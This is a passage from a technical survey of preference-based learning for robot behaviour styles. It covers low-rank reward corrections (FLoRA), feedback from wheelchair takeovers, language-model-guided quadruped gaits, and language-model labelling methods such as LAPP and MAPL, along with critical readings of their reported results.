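A large β describes someone who nearly always makes the best push, and β = 0 describes someone who pushes at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with the preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm considers only two preferences, staying near the person or staying far away. A push in the preferred direction has a penalty of 0, and a push in the other direction or down towards the table has a penalty of 2. Under either preference, the probability of a downward push is 0.25% if β is 3 and 33% if β is 0, so β = 0 best explains repeated downward pushes. The person is pushing with a purpose, but the pushes look random under the robot's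 model. This is a sign that the model is missing something, so the robot can avoid learning the wrong preference from these pushes.

Bobu and colleagues point out that this check works less well as the space of possible explanations grows. With many explanations available, a robot can usually find one that roughly fits a single push and treat whatever doesn't fit as noise. It may need a lot of varied feedback to rule them all out. Their tests covered only motion planning with a few possible preferences. Neither TacStyle nor PECAN includes such a check.

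Another option is to let people extend the space. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask people to name the qualities that matter to them, such as speed or carefulness, and then compare clips on each one separately. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this beat methods that used only success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. A designer no longer has to foresee every quality, but somebody presumably still has to compare clips for each new one. A user with an unusual preference would then be nearly back to teaching one style at a time, as Zhou and Dragan did.

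A robot can lose even a preference inside the space when it learns a new task. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to follow pairs of phrases such as "grasp low" and "grasp high". On two new simulated tasks, it followed the phrase in 80% and 88% of trials before any further training. Ordinary training on demonstrations of the new tasks, without the phrases, reduced this to 52% and 50%, about what it would score by ignoring the phrase.

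The researchers prevented most of the loss by having the robot label the new demonstrations itself. It had already learned to recognise a low or high grasp in recordings of other tasks, and across five kinds of preference its labels for new tasks were right 96.4% of the time. Training on those labels kept the two figures at 83% and 90%. A real robot arm followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary training. The new demonstrations still had to include both styles, and the robot still could not follow a preference outside the original list of phrases.

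## Adding a preferred style to a robot that already knows its task

The robot that Hong and colleagues trained lost its styles when it learned new tasks. A robot can also forget how to do its task when it learns a new style. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden studied this problem in *FLoRA*. They keep the original reward model and learn a small correction to it.

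### Closing a drawer from the right

The researchers' main example is a simulated robot arm that closes a drawer. Its reward model had already learned the task from 5,000 labels. To teach the arm to close the drawer from the right, they collected 200 new labels that favoured clips of it doing so over clips of it working from the left.

The simplest approach is to refit the whole reward model on the new labels. When Marta and colleagues plotted the refitted model's rewards for many moments of the task, only a narrow region still had a high reward. A policy trained on these rewards learns to avoid the left side, but it may push against the table from the right and never close the drawer. The researchers call it *catastrophic reward forgetting* when fitting a reward model to a few new preferences ruins its scores for the original task.

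Training the reward model on only the new style labels can undo what it learned about the task, because the loss ignores the old labels and a network can fit 200 new ones in many ways. Suppose the network measures how close the hand is to the drawer, and the original model gives that measurement a weight of +1. In the new clips, the hand is closer to the drawer when it is on the left (1.0) than when it is on the right (0.7). The trainer prefers the right, but the original weight gives the left-hand clip a higher score. Changing the weight to −1 puts the right-hand clip ahead by 0.3 per step, or 15 over a 50-step clip, which fits the label almost perfectly. But the arm now loses reward whenever it approaches the drawer, from either side.

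The original labels would have counteracted this change if they included comparisons between arms that reached the drawer and arms that didn't. A label on two clips that both show the drawer closing gives no evidence that closing it matters.

### A small correction to frozen weights

The reward model has three hidden layers of 256 units each. The connections from one of these layers to the next form a matrix W with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, and full refitting can change all of them. Marta and colleagues freeze W and add a correction by *low-rank adaptation*, a technique from language models:

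output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

Here *x* is the list of 256 numbers from the previous layer. The matrix A reduces them to *r* numbers, where *r* is the rank, and B turns these into adjustments to the layer's 256 outputs. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × 256 + 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights, an eighth of the original 65,536. The factor α/r, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model gives the original rewards until it learns from the first new labels.

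The rewards can still change when W is frozen, because the correction applies to every input. The correction could change the weight on closeness from +1 to −1, since changing how a layer uses a single input takes a correction of only rank 1. The low rank does prevent many unrelated changes at once, but even that limit is loose, because the two square layers alone have 16,384 adjustable weights, about 80 for each of the 200 labels.

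Marta and colleagues measured how much each reward model differed from the original, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite. FLoRA's model scored 0.216 and the fully refitted model 0.327, so FLoRA's correction changed the original about a third less than full refitting did.

Varying the rank from 2 to 32 made little difference to style on the Half-Cheetah. The strength of the correction mattered more. A stronger correction made the robot follow the preferred style more and the original task less, so someone still has to choose the balance between them, as with a handwritten reward.

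### Results on six simulated tasks

The researchers compared FLoRA with full refitting and two other methods. *SURF* gets more training data from the same human answers. It shortens labelled clips while keeping their labels, and it labels new pairs with the reward model's predictions when the model is at least 99% confident. *Co-training* refits the model on both old and new labels, so it works only if the old labels are still available. All four methods trained their policies with PEBBLE, the algorithm used to train the two-legged Walker.

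On the drawer task, the style score is zero while the arm is anywhere on the right, and drops as it moves further left. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Task, 200 labels | Style, 200 labels | Task, 400 labels | Style, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3,506 | −126 | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2,432 | −29 | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| Full refitting | 2,971 | −18 | 3,412 | −10.7 |

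With 200 labels, FLoRA preserved task performance better than full refitting but did much worse on style. Its task advantage is uncertain, because the gap is 605 points and the reported margin on each average is around 900. But a good style score means little on its own, because an arm can get a perfect one by staying on the right and never touching the drawer. With 400 labels, FLoRA beat full refitting on both measures.

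The co-training result doesn't fit the forgetting explanation well. Co-training used the old labels, which should have kept the robot from forgetting the task, yet with 200 new labels it produced the lowest task reward of the four. This may be chance, since each average covers only five runs.

FLoRA is clearly better at preserving a robot's performance on its task than at teaching it a style. The researchers tested four methods on six tasks with two label budgets each, for 12 comparisons. FLoRA earned more task reward than full refitting in all 12 and had a better style score in eight. Its largest relative gain in task reward was in pressing a button, where it earned 1,044 with 200 labels and full refitting earned 210. But FLoRA had the best style score of the four methods in only two comparisons, and it had the worst with 50 labels on the Walker.

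The best evidence for the correction itself comes from adding it to SURF. SURF with the correction earned more task reward than SURF alone in all 12 comparisons and scored better on style in 11.

FLoRA needed 20 to 400 new labels in these tests, but the original reward models had used 500 to 20,000. Every policy also learned from scratch on the adapted reward. The method therefore reduces the labeling people must do when someone wants a second style, but these tests don't show that it reduces the experience a robot needs for training.

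### A robot that follows a person

Marta and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Spot had already learned in simulation to follow a person from any direction, and the researchers taught it a new style, staying on the person's right. After 100 labels and a million simulated steps, they ran the policy on the real robot without further training. They placed a person at 20 different positions in a space 3 metres square and tracked both person and robot with motion-capture cameras.

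| Measure over 20 episodes | FLoRA | SURF | Full refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from goal (m) | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.61 |

Success means coming within half a metre of the goal position beside the person. A near collision is an episode in which Spot's built-in collision avoidance took over. SURF succeeded in 15 episodes and FLoRA in 13, a difference too small to rank them. The difference in near collisions, eight against two, is more interesting, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

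Full refitting succeeded in only 10% of trials, but its average distance from the goal was almost the same as FLoRA's. Together, these figures mean its 18 failures must have ended between 0.62 and 0.68 metres away on average. Many were probably near misses, so a slightly more generous limit could have raised its success rate substantially. SURF failed only five times, but those failures must have averaged at least 3 metres from the goal, about the full width of the room. The success rates alone don't show this difference in how far the failures were from the goal.

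The second test on a real robot used a Franka arm, and the style was to close a drawer slowly. The arm learned from 200 labels in simulation. Over six episodes per method, FLoRA pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.58 cm, SURF by 1.40 cm and full refitting by 0.05 cm. FLoRA's arm was also the slowest, at 0.018 metres per second compared with 0.029 for SURF and 0.023 for full refitting. Doing best on both measures is a good sign, because the fully refitted arm kept moving but hardly touched the drawer. No method closed the drawer completely, which the researchers attribute to its spring behaving differently from the simulated one.

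### Styles that already had a formula

A synthetic teacher, rather than ordinary users, supplied the labels for all the reported results, using style rewards that the researchers had written by hand. These rewards were the sideways position of the simulated arm, the body height of the Walker and the four-legged robot, and the head height of the Half-Cheetah. Someone who has such a formula can add it to the reward and needs no labels. The formulas are useful for measuring performance, but the method is meant for styles that nobody can write as a formula.

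About 10% of the synthetic teacher's answers were wrong. People tend to make mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart, and those pairs mattered most in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment.

The teacher also added the task reward to the style reward when it scored a clip, so its labels contained information about the task. If it added them at the sizes shown in the drawer table, the task would have decided most labels, and the side would have mattered mainly when two clips did about equally well on the task. A person asked to look for a style may pay less attention to whether the drawer closes, and their labels would then do less to preserve the robot's performance on the task.

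Marta and colleagues say they saw no difference on the tasks for the two real robots when they answered the queries themselves, but they give no figures. They also did not ask anyone to rate the finished behaviour. So it remains unproven that an ordinary user could teach a style this way with 100 or 200 answers, or would like the result.

### Freezing the policy instead

In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked users for their preferences about a robot arm that feeds a seated person with a spoon. They froze the policy already trained for feeding and trained a second network to modify its actions.

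For each situation, the computer draws ten actions from the frozen policy, ordered from most to least likely, and the second network modifies each one. This network is trained mainly to keep the modified actions close to the originals and to rank them as the person's reward model would. The robot therefore learns to prefer some of its existing options over others, with small adjustments.

In simulation, with 5,000 labels from a synthetic teacher for each type of user, this approach lowered the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points across three care tasks, compared with 11 to 22 points for refitting the whole policy. The simulated personalisation scores are less informative because they came from the same learned reward models that guided the training.

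Eight people then gave 200 labels each, ten from watching the real arm and the rest from videos. They rated the results from 1 to 5 for personalisation and overall satisfaction. Refitting the whole policy made the robot seem more personalised than the original, but did not significantly improve satisfaction. The researchers suggest that, for example, the arm slowed down for cautious users but stopped with the spoon too far from their mouths. The frozen policy with modified actions scored significantly higher than both alternatives on both ratings.

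Although the study was small, with eight people and three trials per method, it shows why forgetting matters outside a benchmark. Participants noticed that the robot had adopted their preferences but were no happier with it.

### Larger policies and stronger styles

Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models don't reliably follow a style requested in words. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model called π0.5 simulated tasks with added preferences about motion, such as moving faster or avoiding an object. It completed 97.5% of the tasks but scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preferences. It would get that preference score if every successful run received the lowest grade above zero, which is worth a quarter of full marks.

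Li and colleagues then trained the model with low-rank corrections in two ways. Its success rate on tasks without a preference was 52% when it learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, and 91% when it learned from a mixture of both. A low rank alone therefore did not prevent forgetting, but including examples of ordinary behaviour did. On tasks with a motion preference, the model trained on the mixture succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 90% for a model trained on preferences alone. Li and colleagues were correcting a policy, however, whereas FLoRA corrects a reward model.

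Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tested how far preferences can push a robot beyond what it already does. In each round the robot performs its task a few dozen times, and the user picks the runs they like best. The computer trains the policy to produce two kinds of behaviour, one like the chosen runs and one like all successful runs so far, and then exaggerates the difference:

new movement = ordinary + 5 × (preferred − ordinary)

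If the ordinary movement lifted a cube to 10 cm and the preferred one to 11 cm, the formula would give 15 cm. The program applies the formula to small pieces of movement, so the effect on height is less direct. The next round starts from the new behaviour. Three rounds of 50 runs made a real arm carry a cube at 19.8 cm, up from 10.7 cm. Its success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

In simulation, steering strongly toward the preferred style reduced success by 20 to 30%, and in one task success fell to about 30%. In that task, the original policy had behaved almost identically every time. To test whether this was the cause, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm, one with heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other with heights from 14 to 16 cm. After steering, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm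 with over 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50%. A robot that has learned several ways to do its task is evidently easier to restyle. In the simulated tests, though, the preferences were again rankings by a computed score such as height.

### One person's wheelchair

People can also show a preference by correcting the robot as they use it. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a self-driving electric wheelchair to one user, who could take over with the joystick at any time. Nearly five hours of driving produced 1,117 takeovers. A person usually reacts after the chair has begun to go wrong, so the method uses moments from the four seconds before a takeover. For each moment, it constructs a path to where the user steered and trains the model to prefer that path to the one the model had planned.

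On a 1.6 km route, takeovers fell from 55 to 28, raising the average distance between them from 29.2 to 57.4 metres. The wheelchair also kept its existing driving ability. On general test data, its sideways error was practically unchanged, although its overall position error rose from 0.213 to 0.237 metres.

But it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from matching the user's style. Leftward corrections fell from 38 to 15 while rightward ones stayed at 12, so the chair may just have stopped drifting to the right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't separate learning a user's taste from correcting faults. The figures also come from only one recorded drive per version. On a different route of 1.9 km, the adapted chair needed 80 takeovers, or about one every 24 metres.

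Adapting a robot to each person separately also requires a new training run for each new preference, and Spot's new style took a million simulated steps. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that refitting a policy for every new preference is impractical once robots are in use. Robledo and colleagues avoid refitting by letting users choose from styles the robot has already learned. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping similar users, pooling their labels and training one policy per group. Pooling helps when each person gives only a few unreliable answers, but a user with unusual tastes gets the style of the nearest group.

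## Language models as helpers in learning quadruped styles

Retraining a robot for every new preference and answering hundreds of queries both take time. A language model can reduce both if it can roughly predict what the user wants. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, Stanford University, 2025) describes a robot whose user asks for a "happy" walk and then ranks four suggested walks. The robot then produces a new walk fitted to that ranking.

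### Ranking four walks

The robot, Pupper v3, has four legs with three joints each. Five numbers define its style: forward speed, body pitch, and one number for each of three gaits. The gaits are the trot, the bound, and the pace, in which both legs on one side move together. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-written terms, one for each number. The pitch term, for example, depends on the squared difference between the robot's pitch and the target.

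Clark and colleagues trained a single policy in simulation on randomly chosen settings. The policy receives the settings as an extra input, as Kobayashi's policy receives the mood, so a new style needs only five new numbers and no retraining. Finding the numbers takes four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 receives the user's request, along with examples in which an expert has described various settings in words. It proposes several different settings. For "happy", it suggests trots and bounds at various speeds and pitches.
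2. The robot performs a walk with each of these settings, and the user ranks the walks from best to worst.
3. The computer finds the settings whose reward best explains the ranking under the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The policy receives those settings, and the robot walks in the new style.

The fitted walk can be one the user has never seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four walks differ only in speed, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second, and that walks closer to the target speed earn a higher reward. The user ranks 0.6 first, then 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The user prefers 0.8 to 0.2, so the target must be above their midpoint, 0.5. The user also prefers 0.4 to 0.8, so the target must be below 0.6. Only a target between 0.5 and 0.6 fits the whole ranking, and none of the four walks has a speed in that range.

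This works only if the suggested walks fall on both sides of the target. If all four are too slow, the user prefers the faster walk in every pair, and the ranking sets no upper limit on speed. Random suggestions can also miss the target gait, since four random choices among three gaits leave out any particular one about 20% of the time. The language model is used to suggest walks close enough to the target for a ranking to be informative.

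Clark and colleagues report good results with "as few as four queries", meaning four ranked walks. Ranking four walks compares every pair of them, which gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons. Eight walks give 28 comparisons, and twelve give 66.

The computer then creates more comparisons from each pair by cutting the clips into shorter ones. The researchers assume that a user who prefers one walk to another would also prefer any short stretch of the first to any short stretch of the second. For walks of *T* steps and stretches of *k* steps, they count *T* − *k* stretches per walk, which gives (*T* − *k*)² comparisons per pair. If, for example, walks had 100 steps and stretches had 25, each pair would give 75² = 5,625 comparisons, and the whole ranking would give 33,750.

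These extra comparisons add no new human judgement, because there are only 24 ways to order four walks. The assumption behind them is reasonable for a steady walk, where any half-second looks much like the next, but it would fail for a style that consists of a sequence, such as a playful crouch followed by a leap.

### Tests with a program and with people

To measure accuracy, an expert chose the correct settings for five moods: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. A synthetic teacher ranked the walks by their reward under those settings. The mean squared error between the expert's settings and the learned ones was 0.223 for Language-Guided Preference Learning. It was 0.455 when the teacher ranked walks with random settings, and 0.821 when the language model chose the settings without any ranking. (The percentage gains stated in the paper don't follow from these figures.)

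The error is hard to interpret because it combines numbers with different units. If it is an average over the five settings, choosing the wrong gait adds 0.4 by itself, because it makes two of the gait numbers wrong by 1. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how often each one found the expert's gait.

Two small studies tested whether people liked the walks. In the first, 11 people watched videos of walks for the same five moods. They preferred the walks from Language-Guided Preference Learning to those from other methods about 76% of the time. The participants hadn't taught the robot these walks, so they were judging someone else's idea of a happy or angry walk.

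In the second study, five people each described two styles of their own, such as nervous or playful, and ranked four walks for each method that needed a ranking. The whole session took about 20 minutes. They preferred the result of Language-Guided Preference Learning about 77% of the time, which matches 23 of the 30 possible comparisons. A sixth participant who always preferred the other methods would have reduced that to 64%. The participants also rated how well each walk matched the intended style, from 1 to 7:

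| Source of the walk | First study (11 people) | Second study (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the language model's suggestions | 5.46 | 5.5 |
| Ranking of random walks | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Language model alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Language model, then corrections in words | not tested | 4.2 |
| Language model's ranking of its own suggestions | 3.90 | not tested |

Corrections in words often failed to improve the walk. Clark and colleagues suggest that describing what is wrong with a gait can be harder than ranking several gaits.

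An expert must still write the reward terms, decide which settings matter and supply the described examples before the user can rank anything. The robot can express happiness only through its speed, pitch and gait, so a user can't get a cheerful sway of the hips. An expert could add a setting for it, but Clark and colleagues warn that both the language model and the ranking may become less effective as the number of settings grows.

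### Reward functions written by language models

In *Language to Rewards* (2023), the method behind the "language model alone" row, the language model chooses numbers for a reward that people have already designed. In *Eureka* (2023), it writes the whole reward as program code. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used Eureka as a baseline for its own method. The language model received the simulation's source code and some advice on reward design, then wrote 16 reward functions. The computer trained robots with these functions, and the language model used the results to write the next 16. After five rounds, the computer kept the best of the 80 functions.

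To decide which reward is best, Eureka needs a numerical measure of success, and nobody has one for something like a graceful jump.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) put a person in that position in *ICPL*, short for In-Context Preference Learning. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward functions, and the computer trains a robot on each. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the code for both rewards, a record of how much each term contributed during training, and an account of how the best rewards have changed from round to round. It uses these to write six new reward functions.

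The researchers count this as 49 queries. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall best from the five round winners takes another four. Counted the same way, Clark and colleagues' ranking of four walks takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 queries.

Clark and colleagues train one flexible policy in advance, and the user chooses among styles it can already perform. Yu and colleagues train 30 policies for each request, which took less than a day on one graphics processor. But their language model can add any reward term that the simulator can compute, and can remove or rewrite terms that produced a bad video.

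On nine simulated tasks with a synthetic teacher, ICPL performed at least as well as PEBBLE and two similar methods while using less than a thirtieth as many queries. It was also competitive with Eureka, which received the true task score. These comparisons use the best of five experiments for each method, so they don't show typical performance.

Yu and colleagues then asked people to teach a simulated humanoid to jump like a human, a task with no obvious formula. The humanoid learned to bend both legs and jump stably, and a clear majority of participants preferred its jump to one produced without human feedback. The finished reward is still program code that an engineer can read and edit.

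### Labels from a language model

In LAPP, the language model answers the queries itself. Jian and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, and gave it numbers instead of video because they considered such models slow, expensive and poor at judging fine movement in videos. For each of 24 steps, the model receives the commanded speed, the body's velocity, rotation, height and tilt, and a 1 or 0 for each foot showing whether it is on the ground. A page of instructions describes the desired behaviour and how to judge it.

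The rest is similar to learning from human comparisons. The computer fits nine reward models to the labels, allowing for a random answer 15% of the time, and averages the three that predict new labels best. For styles that depend on timing, the reward model considers eight steps at once. The robot's total reward is

reward = written reward + β × learned reward

where β is 1 for every task except a backflip. The written reward is the ordinary one for that task, designed by experts.

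The standard for a good clip can change during training. Early on, when most clips show the robot falling, the language model can choose the one in which the robot nearly stands up. Later, the language model can compare gaits. Jian and colleagues therefore refit the reward models on recent clips only. When they instead drew clips from all of training, the robot failed to learn the requested gait or stepping rate. A full training run cost about $3 in language model fees.

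The researchers asked for a bounding gait and measured success with a formula that uses 1 for a foot on the ground and 0 for a foot in the air:

error = average over time of |front left − front right| + |back left − back right|

The robot trained with LAPP had the lowest error. The one trained on Eureka's reward synchronised only its back feet. The one trained on the ordinary written reward did not bound at all, but that reward has no term for bounding, so training did not encourage it.

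The instructions for the language model also contain this formula in words, as a preference for clips in which the two front feet are both on the ground or both in the air, and likewise the two back feet. Anyone who can write that instruction could instead subtract the error from the written reward. Atasever and colleagues got a simulated robot to bound with handwritten conditions. Jian and colleagues did not report trying the extra term, so their experiment doesn't show that labels work better than adding it.

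The researchers also asked for a faster or slower stepping rate while the robot walked at a commanded 1.5 metres per second. These are the results in steps per second:

| Instruction | LAPP | Eureka | Ordinary written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step more often | 4.54 | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| Step less often | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.78 |

If the robot kept to its commanded speed, its steps were about 33 cm long with the first instruction and 90 cm with the second. The result for the faster rate is more convincing because the learned reward had to overcome a term in the handwritten reward that favours long steps by penalising a foot for landing after less than half a second in the air. At the slower rate, both rewards favoured long steps.

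### A backflip on four legs

Jian and colleagues also trained a simulated Unitree Go2 to do a full backflip, a much harder task than the Hopper's because the robot has 12 motors instead of three. They first trained it to jump, then made it lighter and sometimes started it in mid-air while it learned the backflip. With the same preparation, robots trained without the labels reached an average maximum rotation of only 49° with the written reward and 53° with Eureka's.

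The researchers conclude that such complex movement is hard to teach with explicit rewards. Their formula may contain a more specific reason for the first failure. Its rotation speed term adds 1 point per radian per second backwards but subtracts only 0.1 for the same speed forwards, so a robot that rocks back and forth keeps 90% of the points this term gives it for each backward swing. The robot trained on this reward did learn to jump and rock its body up and down. OpenAI's formula for the Hopper has no such imbalance.

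A better hand-written reward might therefore have produced more than 49°. But the labels evidently made up for the flaw, since the successful robot received the same hand-written reward plus the learned one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used comparisons to repair a reward.

The trot, the bound and stair climbing also worked on a real Go2. The backflip was only a simulation.

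### Separate labels for speed, stability and smoothness

LAPP depends heavily on its written reward. When Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that reward and trained simulated robots on LAPP's labels alone, the robots failed to learn a useful walk. In *MAPL*, they argue that the cause is asking the language model for one overall judgement. If one robot keeps to its target speed but wobbles, and another is steady but too slow, the label depends on whether the model gives more weight to speed or steadiness, which may vary from one query to the next.

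In MAPL, the language model GPT-5-mini compares clips separately on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. It repeats each comparison several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. A reward model with three outputs learns from these labels, and a weighted sum combines the outputs into one score. The researchers set the weights by hand. Tracking gets 1.5 and stability 1.0 on all terrains. Smoothness gets 0.1 on flat ground and hills, and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles.

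An expert's reward function provided the correct answers for testing the labels on 100 pairs of clips. For the separate questions, the correct answers came from the matching part of that function.

| Questions to the language model | Overall | Tracking | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's instructions | 68% | – | – | – |
| Three questions in one prompt | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
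| Separate prompts, majority answer | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall labels are not much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, the gap between 63% and 68% is too small to mean anything. The gain in tracking, from 67% to 88%, is large, but separate prompts and majority voting changed at the same time. Voting probably mattered less, because in a training test on flat ground, a single answer per question eventually led to nearly the same performance as several.

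MAPL also changes how the score becomes a reward:

reward = score now − score one step earlier

Microsoft Research subtracted its style reward in the same way. The subtraction also cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, so that constant can't give the robot a higher total reward for falling early. Without this step, MAPL did much worse on all four terrains. The same change often made LAPP and a reward written by a language model unstable or left them stuck at low performance.

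With 500 labelled pairs, MAPL matched or beat the expert's reward at following the commanded velocity on all the terrains. On flat ground it also kept the body closer to level and to its target height. But the expert's reward has ten terms, and some encourage things these measurements don't cover, such as low motor torque, which MAPL's instructions don't mention. A simulated robot could follow its commands well and still strain its motors, and Chen and colleagues did not test a real robot.

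Chen and colleagues describe their instructions as needing little knowledge of robotics, but the instructions mention base height and roll and pitch velocities. The three qualities are also what nearly everyone wants from a walking robot. Users could in principle add a fourth, such as caution, and raise its weight when they want more of it, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

### A particular person's taste

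A language model can label clips according to a user's taste only if its instructions describe that taste. Users in Sripathy and colleagues' study disagreed about how anger should look, but if two users ask for an "angry" walk in the same words, the model can't tell their tastes apart. A user who wanted a different walk from the one the model favored would have to notice the mistake in the trained robot and describe it.

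LAPP's allowance for random answers and MAPL's majority vote help when the language model is inconsistent, but they don't solve this problem. If the language model consistently labels faster gaits as angrier, its labels agree with each other and the reward model fits them well, because nothing in the training data shows that this user wanted a slow, heavy tread.

In the closest test so far, Clark and colleagues had GPT-4 rank its own suggested settings in place of the usual ranking. Viewers rated the resulting walks 3.90 out of 7, compared with 5.46 when the ranking came from the expert's settings. GPT-4's ranking did no better than its direct choice of settings, which scored 4.33. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might be better at judging which settings look happy to most people. But it would still rank from the same request, while a person who watches four walks can express a preference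 that the request left out.

Labels from a language model also seem most accurate for qualities that are easiest to write as a formula, where people need the labels least. In the MAPL tests, accuracy was 98% for smoothness, where the main instruction is to prefer smaller changes of action, and 76% for stability, which combines height, vertical movement and rotation. There is no similar figure for gracefulness because nobody can calculate a correct answer for it.

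The labels can still save work for someone who knows what they want but not how to weigh one criterion against another. In LAPP, the instructions list the criteria, and the language model decides in each comparison whether a better gait makes up for a slightly wrong speed. This is most useful for requirements that a user can state plainly, such as shorter steps.

Neither Jian and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often the language model's labels matched one person's choices between the same clips. A user could check this by answering a few dozen of the queries before training starts. If the user and the model often disagree, the user can rewrite the model's instructions or rank the walks themselves. Clark and colleagues' participants ranked four walks for each style.

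## Sample efficiency compared with standard reinforcement learning

Clark and colleagues' robot could learn a style from four ranked walks because an expert had already written its reward terms and trained its policy. A fair comparison with standard reinforcement learning has to include that earlier work.

If a good hand-written reward already exists, a robot learning from human feedback usually needs about as much experience as it would with that reward, sometimes more, and people also have to supply labels. Feedback can be more efficient when no good reward exists, because writing one takes an engineer's time and often several discarded training runs.

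### Three costs

The comparison has to include robot experience, human labels, and the time an engineer spends writing a reward, watching the result and fixing it.

A reward model mainly saves engineering time, but it requires human labels. A human trainer picks the calmer of two clips, so nobody has to decide whether a penalty should be −0.12 or −0.2. The policy still has to learn by trial and error which movements earn a high score.

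Engineering time is the hardest of the three to quantify. OpenAI's two hours for the backflip formula is a rare published figure. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step. Researchers who leave out parts of the final reward are unlikely to report the hours they spent on earlier versions.

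Training on those earlier versions also uses robot experience. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a round of automated reward design that trained policies on eight candidate rewards for an arm that presses a button. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. A full search in that benchmark trains up to 40 policies, and the later rounds bring smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

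Suppose a robot needs three times as much experience with a learned reward as with a finished hand-written one. The learned reward looks inefficient on a learning curve, but it still needs far less experience overall if the hand-written reward took 40 training runs to get right. This advantage shrinks if the learned reward also fails a few times and someone has to start again.

### The earlier results side by side

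| Experiment | Labels | Source of labels | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight simulated tasks | 700; 1,400 | Program | True reward | Nearly equal; slightly better |
| Gandhi and colleagues, backflip | 350 | People | Hand-coded reward | One flip against two |
| Lee and colleagues, Walker's score | 1,400 | Program | True reward | Equal |
| Lee and colleagues, Walker's gait | 200 | Researchers | Written reward | Two-legged walk against one-legged |
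| Zhou and Dragan, happy arm | 16 | Person | Neutral motion | More expressive to viewers |
| FLoRA, drawer from the right | 200, after 5,000 for the task | Program | Refitting the whole reward model | Higher task reward, worse style |
| Clark and colleagues, users' own styles | 4 ranked walks | People | Ranking random walks | Rated 5.5 against 4.0 out of 7 |
| MAPL, walking | 500 | Language model | Expert's reward | Equal or better at following commands |

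Five of the eight comparisons in the table are with a written reward. In the two where a program gave the feedback, the results were roughly even. Of the two with human labels, one favored feedback and the other favored the written reward, but both experiments were small and their results depend partly on how well the reward was written. So the table gives no reason to expect feedback to require much more or much less robot experience than a written reward.

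### What a synthetic teacher can test

Any benchmark with a synthetic teacher, including the 1,400-label test on the Walker, measures how well a method recovers a known reward. Because no person has to provide the labels, researchers can repeat the test with many methods and random starts. But it can't show how many labels a robot would need to learn a calm walk, since nobody has a reward formula for the synthetic teacher to use.

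A benchmark's own formula may also be a poor measure of what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged whether robots had completed their tasks. Their judgements correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on one set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on assistive-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoids. Recovering the humanoid reward perfectly would therefore still leave a large gap between the robot's score and people's opinion of it. Some of that gap probably comes from the raters, who had to judge speed from videos of strange gaits, but people's opinion is what matters for style.

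A program also never tires, and it can rank two clips that look identical to a person.

A better test would give an engineer and a trainer the same number of hours to teach the same style, give both robots the same amount of experience, and ask strangers which robot has the style. None of the experiments in the table did this.

### Why a learned reward can train faster

In the 2017 tests, a robot trained on 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for steps that lead towards success. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a more exact explanation for human labels in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They argue that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the robot's choices fall short of the best ones available, rather than by the total reward in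 each clip, as the usual model assumes.

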